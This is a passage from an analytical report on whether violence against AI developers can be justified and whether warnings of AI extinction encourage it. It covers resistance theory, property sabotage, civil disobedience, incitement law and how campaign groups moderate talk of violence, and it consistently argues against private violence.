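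Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. He had written that people who defy a law go to jail, and that those who try to escape may be shot. His distinction depends on whether people can foresee the force and avoid it. Taylor could not, so by his test her death belongs with the kind of violence he condemns, even though the officers had a warrant. That seems right, but it shows that force can be lawful even when the person harmed had no way to avoid it.

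A Russian reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* found its distinction between lawful force and other violence strangely unintuitive, then realized this was because he lived in Russia. He said that Russian laws on fraud and extremism are so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets the authorities arrest whomever they like and call it the rule of law. People can't avoid that kind of force by obeying the law. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who limited his claim to well-run states, but his treaty would have to work in Russia too. The reader suggested that it might, if someone convinced Vladimir Putin that AI would shorten his own life.

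The same reader recalled that before the invasion of Ukraine, most Russian dissidents rejected violence even though they had few lawful options left. They thought the regime was better at violence than they were, and that ordinary people would never support them if they started it.

Calling an airstrike "avoidable" also needs some qualification. North Korea's rulers could avoid one by closing the data centre, but the cleaners inside couldn't, nor could the civilians who would die if the strike led to war. So even after giving fair warning, a government that uses force under a treaty still has to meet the conditions of necessity and proportionality.

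*The Psychology of Authority*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the more radical position that no state has genuine authority. Philosophers who defend this view, known as philosophical anarchists, generally mean that officials have no special moral right to command or coerce other people. If they are right, even a ban on chips becomes harder to justify, and an airstrike harder still. But the argument only holds officials to the same moral standards as private individuals, so it gives private individuals no new permission to hurt anyone.

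### When the state breaks its own rules

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante justice, but denied that states always provide the former and private groups the latter. Charles I of England had ruled for eleven years without Parliament and raised money it had not approved. When Parliament went to war with him in 1642, this reader argued, its force was legitimate because it upheld norms the king had broken, not because Parliament was part of the state. That argument is reasonable, but the reader then suggested that people who have no recourse will defend themselves, and that we should not even hope for restraint from sane people with good arguments.

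That last step does not follow from the example. Parliament represented counties and towns, however imperfectly, and issued orders that people could read and dispute. Someone who attacks a researcher acts only on their own opinion. Campaigners against AI can vote, sue, publish and demonstrate instead. The English example is also discouraging because the army later turned on Parliament. In December 1648 it expelled the members who stood in the way of putting the king on trial, and in 1653 Oliver Cromwell used soldiers to dissolve what was left.

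Readers had a similar argument about the American Revolution. One had learned that the colonists declared a new government and then fought only to defend it. Another replied that the fighting began in April 1775, the colonists invaded Quebec that summer, and they declared independence only in July 1776. A third pointed out that the Declaration appealed to rights already established in English law, not to the idea that rebels become legitimate once they are strong enough to win. The colonists' best-known grievance was that they had no seats in the Parliament that taxed them, whereas American critics of AI elect the legislature they are trying to persuade.

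### If the law refuses to act

One reader asked what remains if the law does nothing, given how much money technology companies can spend on politics, and whether any moral principle makes private violence always wrong. Someone replied that on Yudkowsky's view extinction remains, and added that violence would not prevent it because the attackers would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which is much harder than winning a legislative vote. The reply did not address whether private violence is always wrong.

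Most theories of resistance permit some violence against rulers, under strict conditions. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas thought that action against a tyrant should come from public authority and not from the private judgement of a few. The *Vindiciae contra tyrannos*, a Huguenot tract of 1579, allowed magistrates to lead resistance to a lawful king who had become a tyrant, but did not allow private people to take up arms on their own initiative. Locke held that the people as a whole could resist after a long series of abuses. Since 1968 Germany's constitution has given Germans the right to resist anyone trying to abolish the constitutional order, but only if no other remedy is available.

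Few people now condemn the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. He had abolished elections and was murdering millions of people, and no court could remove him. The conspirators also had a government ready to take over. Theories of tyrannicide address cases like this, and they usually require that the ruler has destroyed people's basic rights, that no lawful remedy exists, and that there is a real prospect of something better.

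AI researchers do not rule anyone. Their employers have a great deal of influence, but a legislature could still shut them down, and the courts would enforce its decision. The condition that no lawful remedy exists is not met in the United States and Britain, where courts, elections and protest remain open. It might be met in China, where voters can't remove the government, but a private attacker would be even less likely to succeed there.

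The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends a more permissive view in *When All Else Fails* (2018), arguing that people may resist unjust officials by force whenever they could justifiably use the same force against a private wrongdoer. This view removes officials' special protection but keeps the ordinary conditions of self-defence, which attacks on AI researchers don't meet.

The lawful route is still open after a legislature hears the case for a ban and rejects it. Otherwise, every losing side in a democracy could say that the law had refused to act. The argument that the route is closed is stronger if time is short, because a vote held after the AI is built would be useless. But a short deadline doesn't make an attack more likely to work.

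Campaigners also still have lawful ideas to try, including odd ones. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret as soon as it exists, whatever its source. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that officials could apply this rule to AI models capable of working out such information, which would put those models under government control without a new statute. This might well fail in court, but nobody seems to have tried it.

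### Damaging property

In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), the Swedish academic Andreas Malm defended sabotage as part of the climate movement. He complained that activists had protested peacefully for decades while emissions kept rising. He also thought they wrongly remembered the movements they admired as peaceful. The British suffragettes, for instance, smashed windows and set fire to buildings. Malm opposed violence against people and, though he accepted that destroying property is a kind of violence, thought it quite different because a machine can't suffer. He expected property damage to discourage investment in fossil fuels and push governments to act.

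Damaging property is morally different from hurting people. Most people think a lost hiker may break into an empty cabin to survive a snowstorm but may not kill the owner. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists charged with criminal damage after a protest at a coal-fired power station. The activists argued that they were trying to prevent the greater damage that climate change would do to property elsewhere. They had hurt nobody, acted openly, and let a court judge them.

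Critics of Malm's history point out that British women first won the vote in 1918, nearly four years after the suffragettes had suspended their campaign, and historians still disagree about whether the property damage helped. Others worry that an attack on a building can turn into a fight between people, because owners may lawfully use reasonable force to protect their property. The public may also not distinguish between damaging property and hurting people. A small number of arsons and similar acts made "ecoterrorist" an ordinary word, although hardly any environmentalists had committed such acts.

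Saboteurs also can't be sure that a building is empty. In August 1970, opponents of the Vietnam War bombed a University of Wisconsin building in the middle of the night because it housed a mathematics centre funded by the army. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who was working late and had nothing to do with the centre. The bombers didn't intend to kill him, but they put his life at risk without his knowledge, and calling the attack "sabotage" doesn't seem to excuse that.

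Malm's argument is weaker for AI even if he is right about the climate. Closing one coal-fired power station reduces warming slightly, so a partial success is worth something. Stopping one AI company gains very little if the others carry on, as Yudkowsky points out in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. When a fossil fuel source is shut down, another supplier may meet the demand, but at least some of the reduction in emissions may last. So a person could accept Malm's case for damaging a pipeline and still have no reason to damage a data centre.

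Stop AI counts property damage as violence and rejects it. This report distinguishes the two, but Stop AI's rule is sensible for a small protest group because members don't have to decide under pressure how much damage is acceptable, and neighbours and police know what to expect.

### Breaking the law without harming anyone

Stop AI accepts some illegal protest, such as blocking a company's entrance, while PauseAI rejects all illegal action. Both groups are nonviolent, but they disagree about whether campaigners should obey the law while it permits AI development that they think could kill everyone.

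The American philosopher John Rawls defined *civil disobedience* as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. He saw it as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and thought people should normally try legal means first. Protesters who accept arrest show that they respect the legal system even while they break one of its rules. Martin Luther King gave a similar account in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, and openly said that he wanted protest to create enough tension to force a city that had refused to negotiate to face the issue.

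A blockade is mildly coercive because it physically stops people from going to work, but the staff lose some time, nobody gets hurt, and the police can end it within hours. Stop AI has also tried to use the courts as a platform. Before the trial of members charged over a blockade at OpenAI, the group said it wanted an ordinary jury to consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. Someone who attacks a researcher also ends up in court, but only after he has decided on his own to punish the researcher and done so.

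PauseAI's stricter rule has practical advantages. A group is in a better position to ask governments to pass and enforce a new law if it obeys the existing ones. The rule is also easier to explain to a nervous legislator than a policy that accepts some crimes. But it rules out methods that helped the civil rights movement, including peaceful sit-ins that broke segregation laws. Neither group's position commits it to private violence, and the two positions can coexist.

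Hunger strikes are usually legal, so the argument is over whether they are coercive. In September 2025 one man refused food outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and two others did so outside Google DeepMind's in London. The London protesters wanted the head of DeepMind to say publicly that he would halt work on more powerful models if the other leading companies did the same. A person who threatens to starve unless a company gives in is applying pressure, but he threatens to harm only himself, and the company remains free to refuse.

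Mohandas Gandhi's 1932 fast, the subject of the most famous dispute of this kind, was coercive largely because of what other people might do if he died. He was fasting to the death against a plan to give the people then called untouchables separate representation in Indian legislatures. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, had fought for the plan but gave way, partly because he feared that Gandhi's death would lead to reprisals against his people. He later called the fast "a foul and filthy act". Nobody was threatening reprisals over the fasts outside the AI companies' offices, so the pressure on the companies was mostly moral and not very strong.

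After the attack on Altman's home, one reader suggested that unlawful violence can send the same signal as a hunger strike, that somebody takes the danger seriously enough to suffer for it. But a hunger striker makes the sacrifice himself, while an attacker mainly shows that he is willing to harm other people, who have good reason to fear him whatever he believes.

A hunger strike can still kill the striker, and a movement that expects the end of the world will attract some people who are already in despair. Organisers who praise sacrifice should be very careful about whom they let volunteer.

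## Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

In the days after the attack on Altman's home, people argued about whose words had led to it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that pause campaigners' rhetoric was "out of control" and had always had the potential to cause violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose newsletter criticises alarm about AI, said that talk of extinction "radicalizes the most vulnerable individuals". The Straits Times reported both remarks. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, reports that Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the attack the "logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

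Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. His complaint was broader than the other three. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that he also mocked people who promise everyone a life of painting watercolours by the beach, and said AI companies had explained the benefits of their products badly.

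The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn* says that several of Lehane's colleagues on OpenAI's technical staff, including people who work on alignment, publicly disagreed with him. One of them, Wolfe, accepted that a few bad actors might have encouraged the violence, but thought it was bad for public debate to call all critics "doomers" and tell them that voicing their concerns was inappropriate. Soares denied that merely mentioning extinction incites anyone. Mowshowitz thought that people who expect AI to kill everyone should say so plainly, though he wanted some of them to change their language.

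This dispute mixes up whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely, whether the people who give them are to blame if they do, and whether the warnings are true. The truth of a warning doesn't determine whether it could push an unstable person into violence. After the attack, one policy commentator wrote that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to it and had to stop. Mowshowitz pointed out that she gave no argument about whether the idea was correct. As Yudkowsky had said, the attack has no bearing on whether it is.

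### What a few cases can show

The case for a causal link rests partly on what two men said. Before the attack, the accused man told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, according to Tech Policy Press. Weiss-Blatt read his posts on PauseAI's forum and concluded that ideas about extinction had radicalised him over a long period. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* cites statements by the Stop AI co-founder who disappeared in 2025. He said that almost anything he did would be justifiable, since he believed OpenAI was going to kill every living thing.

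It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. As Mowshowitz says, nobody knows how far PauseAI's language affected the accused man and how far he sought out PauseAI because he was already frightened. Warnings also came from the AI industry, not only from campaigners. According to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), the document police found cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 per cent.

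Tech Policy Press also cites the Zizians, a small group on the edge of the Bay Area's rationalist community whose leader came to see AI as a threat and to accept violence. The group is linked to six deaths: a landlord, a border patrol agent, a member's parents and two of the group's own members. None of them was an AI researcher. The case suggests that apocalyptic ideas can hold a dangerous group together, but not that they lead people to attack AI companies.

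One attack can prove little about whether the warnings encourage violence, because nobody knows how many attacks there would be without them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million people take the warnings seriously, and that without the warnings each would have a one in ten million chance of attacking somebody in AI in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year would be about 10 per cent. If the warnings made each person ten times as likely to attack, that chance would rise to about 63 per cent, so an attack would be fairly good evidence that the warnings had an effect. But if each person's chance without the warnings were one in a million, we should expect about one attack a year even if the warnings did nothing.

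The same calculation shows why both sides can sound right. Campaigners correctly say that almost everyone who hears the warnings remains peaceful, but this would still be true if the warnings had made violence ten times as likely. Tech Policy Press cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone because of that belief.

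Experiments on political language offer some indirect evidence. In 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors, such as politicians "fighting" for a cause, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. However, he measured only what people said they would support. He also tested combative language, so his findings apply more to a speech that calls a chief executive a murderer than to a sober estimate of extinction risk.

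### Illness, company and imitation

The accused man's parents and lawyer have spoken of a mental health crisis. Mental illness is fairly common among people who carry out political violence alone. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 such people in the United States and Europe, including some caught while planning, and found that nearly a third had a history of mental illness. Most had no known history, and the vast majority of people with a mental illness never hurt anyone.

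Illness and ideas can also both contribute to an attack. An illness may leave someone less able to cope with a frightening idea, and the idea may then affect whom he blames. If so, the same person might have fixed on a different fear and attacked someone else had he never heard of extinction risk. The warnings would then have redirected some violence toward people such as Altman without adding to the total.

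The evidence on the role of online communities is also mixed. The accused man spent time in forums about AI risk, which fits Lubrano's view that people like him are rarely truly alone. But the two campaign groups whose forums he used both told him that talk of violence would get him banned. Most of the enthusiasm for the attack came from elsewhere. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes people who knew the field condemning the attack, while Instagram users posting under their full names joked about it and asked where they could contribute to bail.

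KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reports that the accused mentioned the UnitedHealthcare killing in an online exchange and talked about doing the same to the heads of technology companies. This is better evidence of imitation than most cases provide, but the example he had in mind concerned health insurance rather than AI.

Research on whether people imitate violence has had mixed results. In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues found that mass killings with guns in the United States made further ones more likely for about 13 days. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek later examined similar data and found no significant effect. Both studies covered far more cases than are available to anyone studying attacks on AI companies.

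### Research on anti-technology extremism

In *Stop the Machines*, a book on this kind of extremism, Lubrano distinguishes three types of grievance against technology. *Material* grievances concern lost jobs, exploitation and inequality. *Ontological* grievances concern technology's effect on people's sense of who they are, including a loss of meaning or control over their lives. *Existential* grievances concern the belief that technology threatens humanity, nature or civilisation. The residents who opposed the Indianapolis data centre because of its water and electricity use had a material grievance, and the Reddit user who complained that AI turns human life into a commodity had an ontological one. Fear of extinction is an existential grievance, the only type that critics of "doomers" usually have in mind.

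Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, has applied these ideas to AI. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) summarises his framework, in which AI creates grievances by changing the economy, state power, and people's social and personal lives. He also identifies an "accountability gap". When an algorithm rejects someone's benefits claim, no official has decided to hurt that person, so there is nobody obvious to blame, and people may direct their anger at whoever is most visible. This explains fairly well why someone might target a city councillor over a data centre. It seems less useful for extinction risk, because people who fear extinction generally think they know which companies are responsible. Veilleux-Lepage built the framework from historical comparisons and has not tested it against a representative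 set of cases.

He also places some of the blame on the industry, arguing in Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, that enthusiasts who describe AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. This is plausible. A person who hears that the change will come whatever anyone does has little reason to write to a legislator, whereas Yudkowsky pairs his warnings with a proposal for a treaty. Hopelessness may contribute more to violence than alarm does. If so, a campaigner who says that everyone will certainly die and nothing can prevent it is doing the same harm as the enthusiast, but no study has compared the two.

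Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that people who think votes and laws can restrain AI companies are much less likely to turn to violence. Altman had responded to the attack by asking everyone to calm their rhetoric and work through democracy. Newton noted that Altman himself had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that OpenAI had since lobbied against several attempts to regulate it. Wright likewise saw no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments did more to cause the attack than the $50 million that OpenAI's president had donated to a political fund opposing AI regulation. Wright admits that he is speculating about the attacker's motives, as is everyone else in this dispute.

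Extinction is also only a small part of what angers violent opponents of technology, so they would still have grievances if campaigners stopped talking about it. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism, sees the April attack as part of an escalation that had gone on quietly for years. Its other examples from the same weeks include an anarchist cell that allegedly sabotaged electrical equipment in France and a man arrested in Rome who allegedly took Kaczynski as his model. According to elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico*, the attackers who killed people at a mosque in San Diego listed AI-generated junk among their complaints.

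Several of the same researchers worry that the authorities will overreact. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that PauseAI and Stop AI express real public concern and should not count as extremist. It notes that the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, asked for negotiations and regulation before some of them began breaking machines. Abrams reports that American law enforcement has started to monitor local opponents of data centres as a possible security threat, although only one of the many opponents of the Indianapolis project is known to have fired a gun.

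### Incitement in American law

In the United States, the legal test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally that there might have to be revenge against the government. The court held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the words are directed to inciting or producing *imminent* lawless action and are likely to produce it. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, it protected an anti-war demonstrator who had said that the crowd would take the street later, because he was not calling for imminent action.

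A warning that AI will kill everyone does not come close to meeting this test. It does not urge anyone to break the law, and violence by a reader months later would not be imminent. Even an essay arguing that attacks on researchers would be right in principle would usually be legal. But someone who told an angry crowd outside a researcher's house to burn it down could go to prison. Britain is stricter. Its offence of encouraging terrorism covers indirect encouragement, including some glorification of past attacks, but a warning that condemns violence would be lawful there too.

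American law treats threats separately. In the 1990s anti-abortion activists published "wanted"-style posters of doctors, and a website listed the names of people who provided abortions. Doctors who appeared on earlier posters of this kind had already been murdered. In 2002 a federal appeals court decided by six votes to five that the material was a true threat, although it never explicitly said that anyone would be hurt. The narrow vote shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a threat, but the deciding factor was that the material named individuals after others like them had been killed.

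Wright thinks the law would endanger liberal democracy if it held speakers responsible for acts they neither supported nor meant to encourage. A government could then silence any movement by citing the acts of its worst follower.

### "Stochastic terrorism" and blame

*Stochastic terrorism*, in the popular sense that an anonymous blogger proposed in 2011, means using mass communication to stir up hatred so that violence becomes statistically predictable, although nobody can say who will commit it or when ("stochastic" means random). The usual example is Scott Roeder's murder of George Tiller, a doctor whom Bill O'Reilly, a television host with millions of viewers, had repeatedly called "Tiller the baby killer". But Roeder had been involved with anti-abortion extremists since the 1990s, and nobody has shown that O'Reilly influenced him.

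One X user whom Mowshowitz quotes calls the idea an unfalsifiable way of tying opponents to crimes they had nothing to do with, and notes that Democrats and Republicans have each used it against the other. A researcher could in principle test the idea by comparing the number of attacks that follow different kinds of speech, but there have been too few attacks to do this, so the idea is unfalsifiable in practice.

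A bigger problem is whether the speaker has to intend the violence. If so, the term does not apply to people who sincerely condemn it. If not, it covers almost any harsh criticism that reaches a large audience. Altman suggested that a critical magazine article about him, published days before the attack, had made things more dangerous. Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) called the suggestion unsubstantiated, and Altman later said he regretted his choice of words. Few people would want journalists to stop investigating powerful companies because a critical article might make an attack more likely.

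Speakers can still sometimes be to blame. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they did not intend, because those deaths were foreseeable. But a drunk driver does the killing himself, while a speaker's words lead to violence only if someone else decides to commit it. A true warning may also save lives, whereas drunk driving helps no one. A reporter who reveals that a factory is poisoning a river has not wronged the manager if a reader later shoots him. She would deserve some blame if she had made up the story, or had published the manager's home address for no good reason.

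Whether a warning is true, or at least rests on good evidence, affects how much blame the speaker deserves, but not whether the warning causes violence. If extinction risk is substantial, silence would take away the public's chance to demand laws that might reduce it. It would also leave frightened people to discuss the subject with whoever was still willing to talk, who might well be the least scrupulous. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he also said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme acts, and that preventing this takes continuous work.

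### Dares to be violent

Some speech in this debate encourages violence more directly than any estimate of extinction risk does. People who make the consistency charge on social media often direct it at a particular campaigner, such as Holly Elmore, as a dare. One user insisted that if AI leaders were likely to cause extinction, killing them would be "clearly justified", and that nobody could coherently deny this.

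Most of these people presumably want to embarrass their opponents and would be horrified if one of them obeyed. But a reader in a bad state may not notice the sarcasm. Mowshowitz quotes an X user known as Teortaxes, who called such dares a bad-faith attempt to provoke a mistake that would suit the people issuing the dares. It is also inconsistent to say that talk of extinction radicalises vulnerable people and then tell those people that they are cowards for remaining peaceful. If words can radicalise people in the way these critics claim, the dares should worry them at least as much as the warnings do.

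The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, have connected an X account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, an advocacy group allied with the industry's main political fund, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the account answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. The connection is an allegation, and there is no evidence that the accused man ever saw the account. If the allegation is correct, some of the violent rhetoric that people attribute to campaigners came from a group allied with the industry.

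### What speakers and groups do about it

The simplest precaution is to condemn violence explicitly and often. Nearly every prominent person who warns of extinction does this, and did it before April 2026. Mowshowitz adds that a condemnation counts for little unless everyone can tell the speaker means it. He criticised PauseAI for using its statement after the attack to argue that the world needs a thriving pause movement to avoid such attacks. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI took a similar risk when she said she hoped the attack would make everyone listen to the public. Both statements were close to what Newton and several researchers say about peaceful outlets, but such statements can sound like demands when a campaigner makes them in the week of an attack.

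Groups also moderate what their members say. In December 2025, when the accused man wrote on PauseAI's forum that it was time to act, a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026). Goldman reports that PauseAI's American branch prohibits violence, vets its volunteers and controls its message. Tan alleges that PauseAI's moderators once deleted a member's post warning about violent talk, but no independent account confirms this.

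Banning someone protects the forum but may not make him any less dangerous. The accused man never returned to Stop AI's forum after the warning there, so nobody on it could argue with him any longer. In about two-thirds of the cases that Gill and his colleagues studied, the attacker had told family or friends what he intended. Someone who hears of such a plan can therefore do more good by keeping the person talking and alerting the police than by deleting the post. Stop AI did something like this in 2025 when, according to City Journal, it announced that its missing co-founder had wanted to buy a weapon with its money, and that others feared he would use one against AI companies' employees. The announcement was probably the most useful thing anyone did, though it was humiliating for a small group that preaches nonviolence.

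LessWrong has had a rule about discussing violence since long before the present alarm over AI. In December 2012 Yudkowsky proposed letting moderators delete any post that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups. The rule did not cover imaginary people, such as those in trolley problems. He argued that talking about violence against real people makes it more likely and makes the site look bad. He also thought the discussion had little value, since only an incompetent criminal would plan a crime on a public website.

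Mowshowitz asks campaigners to stop condemning the people who build AI as "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves, even when the campaigners think these things are accurate. He does not object to predictions about what AI would do, such as saying that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, or giving a high probability of that outcome, provided the speaker believes them.

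### Whether such rules stifle honest argument

Mowshowitz's rule restricts honest speakers less than it first appears to. The main objection is that it asks people to suppress sincere beliefs. Someone who thinks a company is knowingly gambling with her children's lives has made a moral judgement, and "murderer" may be the only word that seems strong enough. But murder means killing someone on purpose, and hardly any AI developer intends to kill anyone. "Reckless" is a more accurate accusation, and still a serious one. The rule would restrict honest speakers more if it spread from insults to criticism in general, so that nobody could say which company had broken which promise.

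Mowshowitz worries about that too. After the attack, at least one person wanted to end activism by non-experts, and others treated any mention of extinction as a call for violence. He says he is willing to negotiate over where to draw the line on tone, but not over whether people may state the danger at all. One reader replied that he constantly belittles people he disagrees with and should take his own advice. That may be fair, but it isn't a reason for others to ignore the advice.

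A more serious problem with banning discussion of violence is that people outside a community may suspect its members privately endorse what they are forbidden to discuss, and members who are tempted by the argument never hear the replies to it. The LessWrong rule evidently did not prevent the 2023 exchange about violence against AI labs. The person who asked the question got better answers than most critics have received, and the moderators would have removed those answers if they had deleted the question.
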